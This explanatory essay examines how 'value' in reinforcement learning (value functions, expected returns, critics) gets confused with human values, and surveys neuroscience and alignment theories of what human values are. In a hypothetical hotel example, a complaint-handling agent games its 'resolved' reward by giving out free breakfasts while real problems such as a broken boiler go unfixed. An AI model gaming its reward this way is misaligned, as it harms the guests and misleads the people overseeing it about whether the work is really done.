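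An engineer who took Heylighen's sentence literally would look at the wrong part of the system. In context, though, he seems to use "value function" loosely for any formal measure of what someone wants. He switches between "value function", "value measure" and "utility function" while discussing King Midas, and his point that such measures leave things out still holds if we substitute "reward function". His conclusion that language models have no autonomous goals rests on a comparison with living organisms and doesn't depend on his loose use of the term.

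Patel's interview with Sutskever shows how easily the meanings of the terms shift in conversation, even between people who know them. They were discussing a patient whose brain damage had removed his emotions. He remained articulate and did well on tests, but took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Patel suggested that the patient had lost something like a value function, which indicates what the end reward of a decision "should be". A value function predicts what the reward will be, so "should" has to mean "can be expected to". Asked for the machine learning counterpart of emotions, Sutskever answered "some kind of a value function thing", though he doubted that there is a great analogy. A few minutes later he suggested that emotions modulate the human value function, which would make them something that changes the function rather than the function itself.

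Sutskever also said that an agent that gives up on a line of reasoning after a thousand steps could "get a reward signal" for the decision that started it. Strictly speaking, the agent's value estimate has dropped, and training can use that drop as a signal, but the agent has received no new reward. Patel later remarked that one could use the term value function for a language model that judges other models' work. The term fits if the model predicts how unfinished work will turn out, but a model that grades finished work is supplying the reward.

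Sutskever clearly explains what a value function is for, and the interview does not mislead listeners about how training works. The looseness would matter more if a listener concluded that emotions and critics are known to be the same kind of thing.

### How much harm has the wording done?

There is little evidence that the shared word causes harm. Heylighen's misplaced term, Roff's argument from history and some loose remarks in an interview are isolated examples, and no one has traced a failed system or a bad policy to any of them. Lambert, who knows the literature well, complains that the double meaning complicates it, but he offers no count. The two large reviews of alignment papers measured how often authors define human values, but not how often readers mistake them for expected returns. The remark about frequent confusion in decision analysis concerns a different pair of terms.

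Researchers could easily test whether the shared word misleads readers. They could give two groups the same description of a trained system, with "value" in one version and "expected return" in the other, and ask each group what the system cares about. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to think that the word slows newcomers down and occasionally misleads a careful author.

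## Which part of a reinforcement learner, if any, corresponds to human values?

The two senses of "value" may be connected. Many neuroscientists think the human brain learns partly by reinforcement. If so, people have something like a reward function and a value function, and perhaps their values are one of these. Other researchers look for human values in what people infer from their rewards, in how they divide up their options, or in concepts they learn from one another.

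Suppose Ruth quit smoking ten years ago. A cigarette would still give her a pleasant rush, and at parties she sometimes feels a pull toward the smokers outside. She sees this pull as an effect of nicotine, not as something she wants. She still sorts cafés by whether they have a terrace, as she did when she smoked. She quit for her health, which she learned to care about at school. Most people would say that she values her health and doesn't value smoking, but the theories disagree about what makes that true.

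### The reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a reward function can represent what a person wants. An inverse learner observes behaviour and infers which rewards would make it sensible, whereas an ordinary learner receives rewards and learns how to behave. If somebody in the Corridor example keeps walking to the Exit despite the penalty on the way, an inverse learner infers that the Exit carries a large reward. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person's reward function scores both the person and the machine, but only the person knows it.

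*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a 2015 proposal by Sezener that equates human values with a reward function in a very literal way. Sezener models a person as a mechanism that produces rewards plus a mechanism that makes decisions. A machine then searches all possible programs for ones that would explain the person's actions, giving more weight to simpler programs. Sezener treats the reward function it finds as the person's values.

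One argument that reward corresponds to human values is that everything else in the learner depends on it. An agent has value estimates only because there are rewards to predict. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who applies neuroscience to AI safety, makes a similar claim about people. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), he argues that all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from a reward function centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem.

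One of Byrnes's reasons is that MuZero, a program that learns to play games, would act at random forever if its reward were always 0, and would never start fighting for justice. Another is that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, parenting and sociability, and Byrnes expects to see the same in humans. He also appeals to Hume's view that no "ought" follows from an "is". A brain that only learned to predict its sensory input would know a lot about how things are but have no reason to prefer one outcome to another.

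These reasons support a claim about where desires come from, but they don't show that people desire whatever triggers reward. Ruth's concern for her health may have grown out of her teachers' approval without being a desire for approval.

Evolution gives an example of ends that grew out of something else. Animals can't observe how their actions will affect the number of their descendants, so they can't learn to maximize it directly. Singh and colleagues, whose work Sotala draws on, asked which reward function would serve them best instead. It is the reward function r that maximizes

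E( F(h) )

where h is the life history of an agent with that reward function, F(h) is its reproductive success, and the average runs over the environments it might face. In one of their simulations, agents could do nothing to help themselves reproduce during the first half of their lives. The best reward function rewarded them for practising simple skills that they would need later. For reproduction this play was only a means, but the agents received reward for the play itself.

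The philosopher Patrick Butlin objected in 2021 that people have desires as well as reward functions, so anyone who builds a machine to learn human values must say which it should learn. The choice matters for someone like Ruth, who wants to stay off cigarettes even though nicotine still triggers reward in her brain. A machine that served her considered desires would not offer her a cigarette, but one that served her reward function might, if the rush outweighed everything else the cigarette would lead to.

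Inverse reinforcement learning can avoid this conflict because its "reward function" is a description that an observer fits to behaviour, and needn't match anything in the brain. If Ruth keeps turning down cigarettes, the observer can assign a higher reward to refusing, whatever nicotine does to her brain. But then the method no longer identifies values with a part of the person, and it has the same problems as revealed preferences. If she smoked again after a terrible week, the observer would have to conclude that her values had changed or that she had made a mistake.

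Another difficulty is that a reward signal is only a number at a particular time, which doesn't identify what the agent values. Aronowitz imagines that Masha, the woman who left her religion, cooks fish and noodles for her sister. Masha might value good food, her sister's happiness or her sister herself, and a burst of reward at dinner doesn't show which. Aronowitz considers a "simple reward theory" on which valuing something means experiencing reward in situations connected with its existence or well-being. On this theory, only the situation in which the reward occurs connects it to Masha's sister.

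Sotala also doubts that a single reward function allows inner conflict. An agent that maximizes one total may find a decision hard to calculate, but it isn't torn the way Ruth sometimes is at parties.

### Sotala's case for the value function

Sotala thinks that human values are closer to the brain's value function. He first argues that people's choices alone don't show what they value, so one has to look at what happens inside them. In one experiment, young children pointed at either a tray with five treats or a tray with two, and received the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often pointed at the five treats even though they understood the rule. An observer who looked only at the results would conclude that they preferred fewer treats.

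Sotala next considers how a learner groups situations. Suppose an action in one state brings a reward, and four other states each offer a way to reach that state. One concept covering those four states is useful to the learner because they are all one step from the rewarding one. A hungry child might come to group a kitchen, a bakery and her grandmother's house in this way. Sotala finds support in a program that DeepMind trained to play 49 Atari games. In Space Invaders, screens that looked different but had similar values ended up close together in the program's internal representation, while similar-looking screens with different values ended up further apart.

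He then defines human values as concepts that a person comes to value for their own sake and that abstract over situations in which the person has received rewards. The brain stores at least part of the value as affect, a positive or negative feeling that attaches to the concept. On this account, friendship is one of a person's values if the idea of it has acquired a good feeling through many rewarding times with friends.

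If feelings represent the value function, they should guide behaviour, and Sotala cites two surveys in which they seem to do so. In one, high school students' feelings about images of health-related behaviours predicted how much they engaged in those behaviours. In the other, American adults' feelings about nuclear power predicted their support for it, independently of their general worldview. These are correlations, and a value function is only one possible explanation for them.

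Feelings also spread in a way that resembles value learning. Someone who fears snakes may turn down trips to the zoo, then become anxious about any occasion when a friend might suggest one. Similarly, in the Corridor example, the reward at the Exit raised the estimate for the Corridor first and for the Entrance later.

Sotala cites evidence from rats, which normally dislike and avoid an intensely salty taste. When researchers deprived rats of salt, the rats began to want that taste even before they had experienced it while deprived. Sotala argues that if feelings encode a value function, we would expect them to adjust to the body's needs in this way.

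The experiment is stronger evidence against a simple stored value function than he suggests. Suppose a rat's estimate for approaching the salt is −5. Under the Q-learning formula, that estimate stays at −5 until the rat approaches the salt and something better than expected happens. The deprived rats wanted the salt before anything better had happened. Their brains must have worked out its worth again, which a more sophisticated learner could do with a model of what the body needs. But the result also fits the idea that the reward function changes with the body's state, so it doesn't single out the value function.

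### Wanting and liking

Wanting something and liking it involve different processes in the brain, and researchers can suppress one without the other. The man with the betting app, for instance, may want to bet long after he has stopped enjoying it. Sotala concludes that feelings of liking may not contain the whole value function. He focuses on liking anyway because he thinks the values that matter most to people involve it, while wanting without liking is closer to a compulsion. He calls this a preliminary conjecture.

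Sotala's choice of liking over wanting fits poorly with his thesis. A value function forecasts reward, and a forecast has to come before the reward, as wanting does, whereas liking is often a response to what is happening now. He has a good reason to say that liking matters more to people, but it isn't a reason to think that liking is the value function.

Valuing things for their own sake raises a related problem. Sotala separates intrinsic values, which survive the loss of the reward that first produced them, from instrumental values, which don't. A boy might play the piano for his father's praise and still love playing after his father dies. Sotala would count this love as an intrinsic value. But if praise had been the only reward, an ordinary value estimate would fall toward 0 once the praise stopped. If the love lasts, either playing has become rewarding in itself, in which case the reward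 function explains it, or the estimate has failed to update. The second explanation seems odd because it treats a person's deepest values as forecasts that he never corrected.

Sotala also acknowledges that his framework isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions, and that the brain may have several reinforcement learning mechanisms instead of one. He admits that the framework would not have predicted the finding that less emotional people tend to make more utilitarian judgments in moral dilemmas.

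### Byrnes on valence

In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, Byrnes describes a brain signal, which he calls valence, that plays a similar role but is closer to wanting than to liking. When somebody thinks "I could open the window", positive valence keeps the thought going and may lead her to do it. If the valence is negative, the thought disappears and another replaces it.

Byrnes describes valence as a "funny mixture" of value function and reward function. It resembles a reward function because pain makes it negative and eating when hungry makes it positive, without any learning. It resembles a value function because it also depends on expected outcomes. For example, the idea of walking to a sweet shop may appeal to a hungry man because he expects to eat sweets there.

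Valence belongs to thoughts, whereas a value function assigns numbers to states or actions. A woman may find the gym appealing when she thinks of keeping her New Year's resolution, but unappealing when she thinks of the noise, the cold and the smell. Going to the gym therefore has no single valence. This lets Byrnes explain mixed feelings simply, which is hard to do if each action has one score.

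It also suggests how people keep track of means and ends. Someone who goes upstairs for a sweater doesn't usually enjoy the stairs. She goes because she is thinking "I'm getting a sweater", which includes the purpose of the climb. Byrnes once wrote that the brain doesn't seem to mark final and instrumental preferences differently at any deep level, but he deleted that passage in January 2026, saying he now considered everything in it wrong, confused or redundant.

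Valence is probably too broad to be the same thing as values. Byrnes considers it almost true by definition that people do something only if the thought of doing it has positive valence, all things considered. If Ruth gives in and smokes, the thought of smoking must have had positive valence at that moment, but a theory of her values has to allow that she acted against them.

### Does the brain store values at all?

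Sotala and Byrnes both assume that the brain has some signal for how good things are. In 2021, however, the neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued that the brain may not ordinarily represent value on a common scale and use it to choose. An animal might instead learn directly what to do in each situation. Researchers have found many neurons whose activity rises and falls with how much an animal appears to value an option, but this correlation can exist without the brain using those neurons to measure value.

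GRPO trains chatbots by reinforcement learning without a critic, the component that learns to estimate value. Successful reinforcement learning is therefore not enough to establish that a learner stores value estimates, though this example doesn't prove anything about brains.

If Hayden and Niv are right, the value function that feelings encode in Sotala's account may not exist. Their argument is less of a problem for Byrnes's theory, which does not need valence to be a precise measurement on a single scale. The theory does need a signal that keeps some thoughts and discards others, and Byrnes accepts that one could dispute whether such a signal exists. Even if the brain had neither a value function nor this signal, people would still have values in the ordinary sense, as they did before anyone studied the brain.

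### Something that people infer from their rewards

People often talk as if they could be wrong about their own values. A man may say he thought he wanted to run a company, but this turned out to be his parents' idea. Alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell take this way of talking seriously in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), which proposes that the brain treats reward signals as evidence about a person's values, much as it treats light entering the eyes as evidence about objects. On this view, values are a hidden variable that a person can't observe directly but that helps explain what she does observe.

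This differs from ordinary value learning because evidence can have more than one explanation. Suppose a woman joins a choir and feels miserable at the first rehearsal. Beforehand, she thought there was a 30% chance that she doesn't value singing with others and, independently, a 20% chance that she was coming down with flu. Assume that either would certainly make her miserable and that nothing else would. The probability of a miserable evening was then 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44, so her misery raises the probability that she doesn't value singing with others to 0.3 ÷ 0.44, or about 68%. If a test then shows that she has flu, the probability returns to 30%, because the flu already explains her misery.

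A Q-learning agent whose states didn't include illness would lower its estimate for choir practice. Wentworth and Lorell make a similar point about drugs. A person who feels a drug rush can conclude that the drug is interfering with her rewards, rather than that she suddenly has new values. Ruth reasons this way about nicotine.

Wentworth and Lorell compare values to Harry Potter, who doesn't exist but whom readers can still learn about and make predictions about. The idea of Harry Potter is useful because thousands of pages would be much harder to summarise without it. In the same way, they argue, a person's values are real to the extent that a consistent set of values compactly describes her rewards. They recognise that this is an empirical claim. If someone's rewards don't fit any such pattern, a sceptic would be right to say that she has no values in this sense.

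Their account also offers a way to tell whether a person's values have changed or the person has only learned what they already were. Ageing and pregnancy alter people's rewards over a long period, so it makes sense to say that their values change. But a man who believes he values power may find, when he has a chance to gain it, that he hates stepping on others to get it. If he would always have felt that way, he has only learned something about himself. The man in the remote cottage could apply the same test. His values probably changed if solitude felt good for years and then stopped feeling good, but he was probably wrong about them if it had never felt good.

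Salt deprivation changes rats' reward from salt from negative to positive, which seems to be a problem for Wentworth and Lorell's account. One commenter on the post objected that the account implies that the rats' values change, when it is more illuminating to say that they always valued keeping their bodies in balance. The response was that the account allows this, because it treats the rats' values as unchanged if a constant concern for bodily balance explains both sets of rewards more compactly than two different attitudes to salt.

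More generally, Byrnes would say that the theory captures desires rather than values. A man with an itchy nose scratches it, so the theory must give scratching a positive score, but hardly anyone would include that among his values. Wentworth replies that people both desire and value peace and justice, so the word "desire" doesn't mark the difference. He adds that by "values" he means whatever lies further upstream and generates rewards, not the rewards themselves, even those someone is about to receive. On that reading, the man might value bodily comfort, which would explain why relief from an itch is rewarding, along with many other rewards.

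The reply helps with the itch, but lasting desires are a harder problem. Desires can also concern the distant future, such as a wish to become a father someday, and people don't regard all their lasting desires as values. According to another reply to Wentworth and Lorell's post, similar to Byrnes's account of valence, something can seem good to a person while the thought of herself pursuing it seems bad. Ruth feels this way about smoking. Another smoker may get the same rush and say that he loves cigarettes and has no wish to stop. Although nicotine gives them the same rewards, Ruth treats the rush as interference, while he treats it as part of what he values.

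The two smokers' readings of the rush are opposites, so something besides reward must decide between them. The likeliest candidate is which desires each smoker approves of having, which is close to what many people already mean by values. Hidden variables always leave some uncertainty, but the smokers' case leaves much more than a case like temperature does. Physicists can't determine the temperature of a gas exactly from the speeds of its particles, but the speeds leave only a tiny range of possible temperatures, and temperature is still a useful idea.

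### How people divide up their options

Aronowitz looks for values in how the model divides the world into states and actions, which the other theories mostly take for granted. For example, Masha might eat a different lunch if she asked herself whether she wanted something spicy, instead of choosing between meat and dairy.

The obvious reply is that how people divide up their options only reflects their values. Aronowitz develops this reply with machines in a hedge maze. A machine that trims the hedges needs to represent their height and length, while one that has to find the way out can manage with a floor plan. Someone who saw only these representations could guess which machine had which job. But the engineer fixed the goal first and then chose the representation that served it best, by this measure:

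value of a representation = expected utility of the best plan made with it − cost of using it

In these machines the goal explains the representation, so it would be pointless to call the representation part of what they value.

Aronowitz argues that people are different because not all of their distinctions come from their current goals. In one experiment, native speakers of French and German watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to press it when somebody changed direction, which French tends to mark with a new verb. Masha's distinctions come from a religion she has left. Revising old distinctions whenever goals change would take a lot of effort, so keeping them may be sensible.

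This shows that people's divisions can have sources other than current reward, but not that those divisions are values, since nobody would say that French speakers care more about turning corners. Aronowitz acknowledges that she knows of no study testing whether people's past values survive in how they now divide up options. Masha may simply have kept a habit, and Ruth's way of sorting cafés looks even more like one.

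Aronowitz's best argument for going further is the example of Hamza, who always picks the option that is best for birds among those he considers. When he buys windows, he compares only single and double panes, although he knows that a visible coating makes far more difference to birds. Most people would call this an oversight if it happened once, but they might begin to doubt how much he cares about birds if he never thought to ask the question that mattered for them. What people notice seems to be part of what they care about, which makes Aronowitz's view more plausible for attention to people and animals than for leftover categories like Masha's.

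Aronowitz's view also leads to different advice. If only rewards count as values, Masha should update her outdated categories. If the categories are partly values, Masha is ambivalent, and could become consistent either by dropping them or by caring about the old rules again. Aronowitz thinks people can learn new values in a similar way. Zaid, who starts out indifferent to birds, spends so much time with his bird-loving brother that he begins to plan in his brother's terms. She thinks this gives Zaid some reason to start caring about birds, but isn't sure whether others will find this intuitive.

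### Words and shards

Many values people mention are abstract, such as honesty or equality, and people may learn them largely through language. A child hears many sentences about honesty and learns to expect the word near "brave" and "fair" and far from "sneaky". Praise and scolding have already given some of these words a good or bad feeling, which can spread to words that often appear beside them. Later she can ask what an honest person would do and act on the answer, even if she expects no particular reward. On this view, basic rewards dominate when people are hungry or in danger, and culture has more influence when they are comfortable.

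This account would explain why people who grow up together tend to share values, why people who share one political opinion often share unrelated ones, and why a book can change someone's values when nothing else in their life has changed. But the account is speculative, and a person can learn what a word means without caring about what it refers to.

Byrnes would say that the motivation still has to come from the reward function. He thinks language models turn observations directly into behaviour, which is profoundly different from how people imitate one another. If he is right, a child copies her parents because something about copying them, such as their approval, is rewarding. The language-based account also needs reward to attach feelings to some words, so the remaining disagreement is about how far values can develop afterwards without further reward.

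In shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed in 2022, a person's values consist of many learned influences on their decisions, called shards. Reward strengthens whatever led to it, forming a shard that becomes active again in similar situations. Ruth may have one shard that draws her toward company, another that favours her health, and a weakened one that draws her toward cigarettes. In reinforcement learning terms, this would place values mostly in the policy, because shards help determine her actions and needn't predict reward.

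According to *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe*, Pope's theory explains the apparent complexity of human values as the combined result of many fairly simple brain circuits that favour different things and interact in a way that resembles bargaining. The same discussion concludes that this is encouraging for alignment, because a bargain among many influences could come out well even if their relative strengths were slightly wrong, whereas a small error in copying a single intricate utility function might ruin the result.

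That may be true when the influences mostly agree. When they are closely balanced, as Ruth's are at some parties, a small change in strength could decide whether she smokes. The theory also needs a way to separate values from other learned influences. A nail-biting habit is a learned influence on behaviour too, but people who have it seldom regard it as something they value.

### Which disputes are about facts?

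Evidence could settle several of these disagreements because they concern how people work. Hayden and Niv doubt that the brain represents value on a common scale. Wentworth and Lorell's theory depends on whether a consistent set of values can summarize a person's rewards. Researchers could also test Aronowitz's claim about the past by checking whether people who leave a religion still divide up their choices as they did before, and for how long.

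Other disagreements would remain even if everyone knew all the facts. Byrnes and Wentworth could agree about why a man scratches his nose and still disagree about whether the theory describes his desires or his values. Sotala's preference for liking over wanting is also partly a decision about which of them to call "value". Aronowitz denies that her own dispute is only about words, because her view gives Masha an option that the simple reward theory doesn't. The two views do give Masha different advice, but the difference comes from a claim about what she has reason to do, which no measurement of her brain could confirm.

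Butlin's question about what a machine should learn is of this last kind. Two engineers could agree that nicotine rewards Ruth, that she sometimes wants a cigarette, and that she is glad she quit smoking. They would still have to decide which of these facts her assistant should act on when she asks it to order cigarettes.

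## How can the two meanings be kept apart?

Two engineers who agree completely about what goes on in a person's head could still misread each other's reports, because one may use "value" to mean an expected return and the other to mean something the person cares about. Researchers have proposed reserving the word for one meaning, replacing it, or dropping it.

To compare these proposals, suppose a hotel chain trains an agent to answer guests' complaints. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the guest marks the complaint as resolved and 0 otherwise. During each conversation, a critic estimates the chance that the guest will mark the complaint as resolved. The engineer sends the hotel manager three sentences: "the agent learned our values", "its values changed during training" and "the value model is misaligned".

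She means that the critic's estimates are mostly accurate, that they rose as the agent improved, and that they are still too high for noise complaints. The manager thinks she means that the agent now cares about guests as the hotel does, that it used to care about something else, and that someone built the hotel's principles into it incorrectly. Neither has noticed that guests will mark almost anything as resolved in return for a free breakfast, so the agent gives out breakfasts and nobody repairs the boiler. A critic could perfectly predict when guests will click "resolved" even though their problems remain.

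### Reserving the word

Arbital's *Linguistic conventions in value alignment*, a reference page for alignment researchers, separates five things and assigns words to them.

| What Arbital separates | At the hotel | Reserved words |
|---|---|---|
| What the programmers said they wanted | Complaints marked as resolved | Desire |
| What they meant, by the standard they would apply if they could see the outcomes | Guests whose problems somebody has fixed | Desire, preference, intended goal |
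| What they should want | Perhaps fair treatment of the night staff as well | Value |
| The AI's explicitly represented preferences, if it has any | Unknown | Preference, utility |
| What running the AI tends to bring about | Breakfasts and clicks | Optimization target, utility |

"Utility" here is used in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, as a numerical ranking of outcomes and gambles that does not imply approval. Arbital gives the example of a machine that maximizes paperclips, for which one outcome has higher utility than another exactly when it contains more paperclips. For readers who know this convention, it addresses part of Roff's complaint about loaded language.

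Under these conventions, the engineer could write "the agent learned our values" only if the agent had learned what the hotel ought to want, which is far more than she means. "Its values changed" would be wrong too, because "value" no longer refers to anything that belongs to the agent. To report the breakfasts, she could say that the agent's optimization target had shifted toward them, which usefully avoids deciding whether the agent has preferences. But she wanted to report on a critic, and Arbital doesn't mention value functions or provide a word for what they contain. She could treat the return as the utility of a whole conversation and call the critic's output an expected utility, but she would have to explain this herself. "The value model is misaligned" would still mislead the manager, who would think it was about a model of what the hotel should want.

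There is little sign that other writers adopted the scheme. Nobody cited it when forum users argued in 2025 about the phrase "human values". IEAI also treats preferences, instructions, interests and values as distinct targets, but credits Gabriel. *Reward is not the optimization target* has the phrase "optimization target" in its title, but it discusses whether a trained agent comes to care about reward for its own sake, which sounds more like one of Arbital's preferences than a tendency to bring something about. These are only a few texts, but the lack of definitions in most alignment papers also suggests that few writers adopted the scheme.

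Russell makes nearly the opposite choice in a passage from his 2019 book that Gardels quotes in *Human-Compatible AI*. Gardels, who edits the magazine Noema, had written that people don't agree on the values AI should adopt. Russell replied that nobody he knows in the field expects to put a single universal set of values into a machine. He blames the confusion partly on the word "values". In ordinary usage, values help people resolve moral dilemmas. As a technical term, value is roughly utility, which measures how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". Russell intends the technical meaning, and recommends saying "preferences" to avoid the moral one.

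The misunderstanding over "value" in this exchange differs from the engineer's, because Russell's technical meaning is not a forecast of the return. Even a careful attempt to separate the everyday sense from the technical one can therefore leave out the sense used in reinforcement learning.

### New words for the technical sense

The engineer could call the quantity an expected return and the network a critic. Her sentences would become "the critic learned to predict the return", "its estimates changed during training" and "the critic is inaccurate". The manager would be unlikely to mistake these for claims about ethics, and the engineer's colleagues already know the terms.

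"Expected return" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the quantity itself or to the critic's estimate of it. Suppose the agent resolved 40% of complaints early in training and 70% later. The average expected return rose from 0.4 to 0.7, and an accurate critic would have raised its estimates to match. If the agent had instead resolved 70% throughout and the critic had started at 0.4, the same change in its estimates would have corrected a mistake. "Expected returns rose" could describe either case, so the writer has to say whether she means the quantity or the estimate, and under which policy. A hotel manager may also think "expected return" refers to money.

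"Critic" also has a human meaning, and a newcomer might picture something with opinions. The word refers to a component, so it can't replace "value" everywhere. GRPO, for example, uses values in the technical sense without training a critic.

Control engineers often count costs instead of rewards, and call the expected total from a state onward its cost-to-go. If the hotel assigns a cost of 1 to each unresolved complaint, a conversation with a 70% chance of success has a cost-to-go of 0.3. The term makes it clear that the number covers future costs, and hardly anyone would confuse it with a moral principle. It is awkward when most rewards are positive. The Entrance, which has a value of 8, would have a cost-to-go of −8, and the agent would have to minimize cost-to-go instead of maximizing value.

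"Reward" is a worse replacement than any of these. Confusing reward with value kept the agent at the Toll. *Reward is not the optimization target* also objects to the word because its pleasurable connotations in everyday English can lead people to assume that a trained agent wants reward.

### New words for the human sense

Using Russell's word "preferences" would make the engineer's first sentence easier to question, because a manager who hears "the agent learned our preferences" may ask whose. But the word leaves out the reasons for overriding some preferences. Russell says that if someone's religious belief requires killing you, your right to life should prevail every time. That is a moral judgement about which preferences should count, and nobody can state it just by listing preferences.

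*Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* objects that preferences in formal models only measure what people care about, so they may become less accurate when a system optimizes hard for them. At the hotel, clicks were probably a fair sign of guest satisfaction until the company trained an agent to produce clicks.

Changing "values" to "preferences" does not prevent the mistake about Alice and the vegetables, because a preference can also be for a means. In the 2025 discussion of "human values", one commenter asks whether someone's preference is to go to the shop or to eat the food she believes the shop has. An assistant that recorded a preference for going to the shop would keep sending her there after it closed.

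"Desires" suits the pull Ruth feels toward the smokers, but it doesn't distinguish that pull from anything she endorses. An agent that "learned our desires" may have learned that guests like free breakfasts. "Goals" is less emotional, but Arbital deliberately lets the word refer to any of the five targets, as well as to things an agent wants only as a means to something else. It also fits some values badly, because a manager can value honesty without treating it as something to be completed.

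Rousse (2025), in *Who Cares About Values?*, traces the history of the idea of human values, argues that it is an inadequate abstraction, and proposes "care" instead. That word removes the ambiguity in some sentences, since "the agent learned what we care about" could hardly mean that a critic predicts clicks. But "what it cares about changed during training" is worse than the same sentence with "values", because it credits the machine with caring.

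### Is it useful to leave "human values" vague?

*Don't use the phrase "human values"* (2025) argues for dropping the phrase because it blurs what people prefer with what is morally good and leaves unclear which humans it covers. The phrase can also carry undefended assumptions, such as that people already value the same things or would come to agree if they thought for long enough. The post recommends specifying whose preferences are meant and which ones, including whether people have them now or would have them after reflection. It recommends the term "moral goodness" for what is good in the abstract.

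One commenter replies that the ambiguity is useful. Newcomers to alignment want to argue at once about which values a machine should have, much as a committee planning a nuclear power plant argues about the colour of the bike shed, because everyone has an opinion on it. The commenter thinks the central problem is how to point a mind at any target at all, and that with a vague phrase, everyone can fill in their own target and move on. The commenter also wants to use "human values" as a placeholder for something in people that is distinct from preferences, goals and morality, and that nobody can yet define.

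A commenter in the same discussion agrees that this makes sense as a strategy, but says readers won't know the writer is using it. The commenter suggests "alignment target" or "developer's goal" instead. The defender of the phrase mostly agrees where those terms fit, but sometimes wants to discuss people's values without mentioning AI. Another commenter doubts that the recommended replacements help much, because "someone's preferences" and "moral goodness" are about as ambiguous until somebody clarifies them.

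Postponing the dispute is reasonable only for work that would be the same whatever the target is, and some alignment work may be like that. But the man with £3,000 needed an assistant that could tell his choices from his considered wishes. The two require different evidence, so a team collecting data has to choose between them early.

The placeholder works even less well in the engineer's first sentence, "The agent learned our values," because it reports a result that nobody can check until somebody specifies the values. "We want agents to learn human values" can state an aim even while people disagree about what those values are. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, make a similar distinction about what Marvin Minsky called suitcase words, which pack several meanings together. They accept such words in everyday speech and as names for broad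 ambitions, as in an academic department of artificial intelligence, but think they cause confusion in technical arguments.

In the comments on *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*, a reader objected to using a loaded word like "values" for whatever feeds into a person's decisions, because those inputs belong to a more basic level of description than preferences do. The author sympathized but had found technical terms just as confusing in a different way. The author was also still confused, and said this would confuse readers too. This is a fair defence of using a vague word for something that nobody understands well, but it doesn't apply to value functions, which have had an exact definition for decades. An engineer who uses "value" to mean expected return can easily say so.

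### Names that promise too much

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticized researchers who gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL. A researcher who calls his main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needed to show, and he may mislead himself most. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 to see whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding, or giving it a name that describes what it does, like NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER. *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts that Melanie Mitchell later included the use of such names among her fallacies in thinking about AI.

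If the engineer renamed her critic G0034, the manager would not understand "the agent learned our G0034" and would have to ask what had happened. Told that "G0034 is misaligned", the manager would ask what it was supposed to match, and the answer is the return. The comparison with McDermott's examples is not exact, because the name UNDERSTAND expressed a hope about the program, whereas "value" seems to have come into reinforcement learning from mathematics and games, where it had no moral meaning.

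In *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024), Alex Turner lists "value function" among the terms that can distort thinking, along with "reward", "agent" and "optimal". He accepts that researchers need some of these terms to communicate, but asks them to at least avoid the terms in their private thoughts. He estimates that he lost about 3,000 hours to such "word games". This is one person's guess about a whole vocabulary, so it is weak evidence about "value" in particular.

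Renaming an established term can also confuse readers. Lipton and Steinhardt note that once a suggestive word has a technical meaning, every later paper must confuse its readers either by using the word or by replacing it. Their example is "deconvolution", which originally meant reversing a mathematical operation called convolution but now refers to a different operation in many papers on neural networks. One paper used "upconvolution (deconvolution)" in an attempt to be clear. Similarly, a student who learned only "expected return" would still have to learn "value function" to read reinforcement learning textbooks.

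But Lipton and Steinhardt also say that researchers have used "fairness" and "opportunity" as labels for simple statistics without explaining the words, and that this misinforms policymakers about how easily engineers can build ethical requirements into machine learning. The hotel manager makes much the same mistake as those policymakers.

One commenter on Turner's post suggests criticizing arguments rather than word choice. If somebody uses a misleading term to reach a wrong conclusion, a critic can explain the term and show where the argument went wrong. Until then, it is better to assume that the speaker isn't confused. This is sensible among colleagues, and Turner replies that he mostly objects to words only when he sees a mistake in the reasoning. The approach helps less with written reports, because the engineer never sees the conclusion that the manager draws.

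Another commenter tries to track both what a speaker may mean and what the words would normally mean, but finds this hard when tired and asks for an example instead. If the manager asked for an example of a value the agent had learned, the engineer might answer "0.7, for a half-finished complaint about towels", which would clear up the misunderstanding.

### Saying it without the word

*Taboo Your Words* (Yudkowsky, 2008) recommends an exercise based on a party game in which players describe something without using its name. In one example, two people argue about whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. When they can't use the word "sound", one says that the tree makes the air vibrate and the other says that nobody hears it, so they have nothing to argue about. The exercise can also reveal disagreements. People who all expect "artificial intelligence" within thirty years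 may find that they expect quite different things when they have to describe it without using that term.

Replacing "value" with a synonym isn't enough. The follow-up, *Replace the Symbol with the Substance*, says the aim is to describe the thing without its usual label. "Expected return" and "preferences" are therefore only a start, and the engineer and the manager also have to say what they would expect to see.

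| Sentence | What the engineer meant | What the manager needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent learned our values" | When the critic gives conversations a 70% chance of success, guests mark about 70% of them as resolved | Does the agent report the broken boiler even when the guest would settle for breakfast? |
| "Its values changed during training" | The agent resolved more complaints, and the critic's average estimate rose from 0.4 to 0.7 | Did the agent start offering breakfasts where it used to call a plumber? |
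| "The value model is misaligned" | For complaints about noise, the critic estimates 0.9, but guests mark only half as resolved | Do the clicks show that the hotel has fixed the guests' problems? |

This proposal separates the two meanings more reliably than the others because it doesn't depend on readers knowing a convention. It also makes both people consider the breakfasts, which they could overlook under the other proposals. The wording is too long to use throughout a paper, but an author can restate "value" once, where it first matters, and use the usual term afterwards. Clear wording won't stop a reward model from absorbing people's expectations, which is a problem for the statistical methods described earlier to address.

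For everyday reading and writing, a short checklist does most of the same work:

- **Whose value is it?** It might belong to the designers, the users, other people the system affects, or the system itself.
- **What is it the value of?** A value function scores states or actions. People also value principles, relationships and one another.
- **Under which policy?** An expected return depends on how the agent will behave from now on. If the policy makes no difference, the writer probably doesn't mean a value function.
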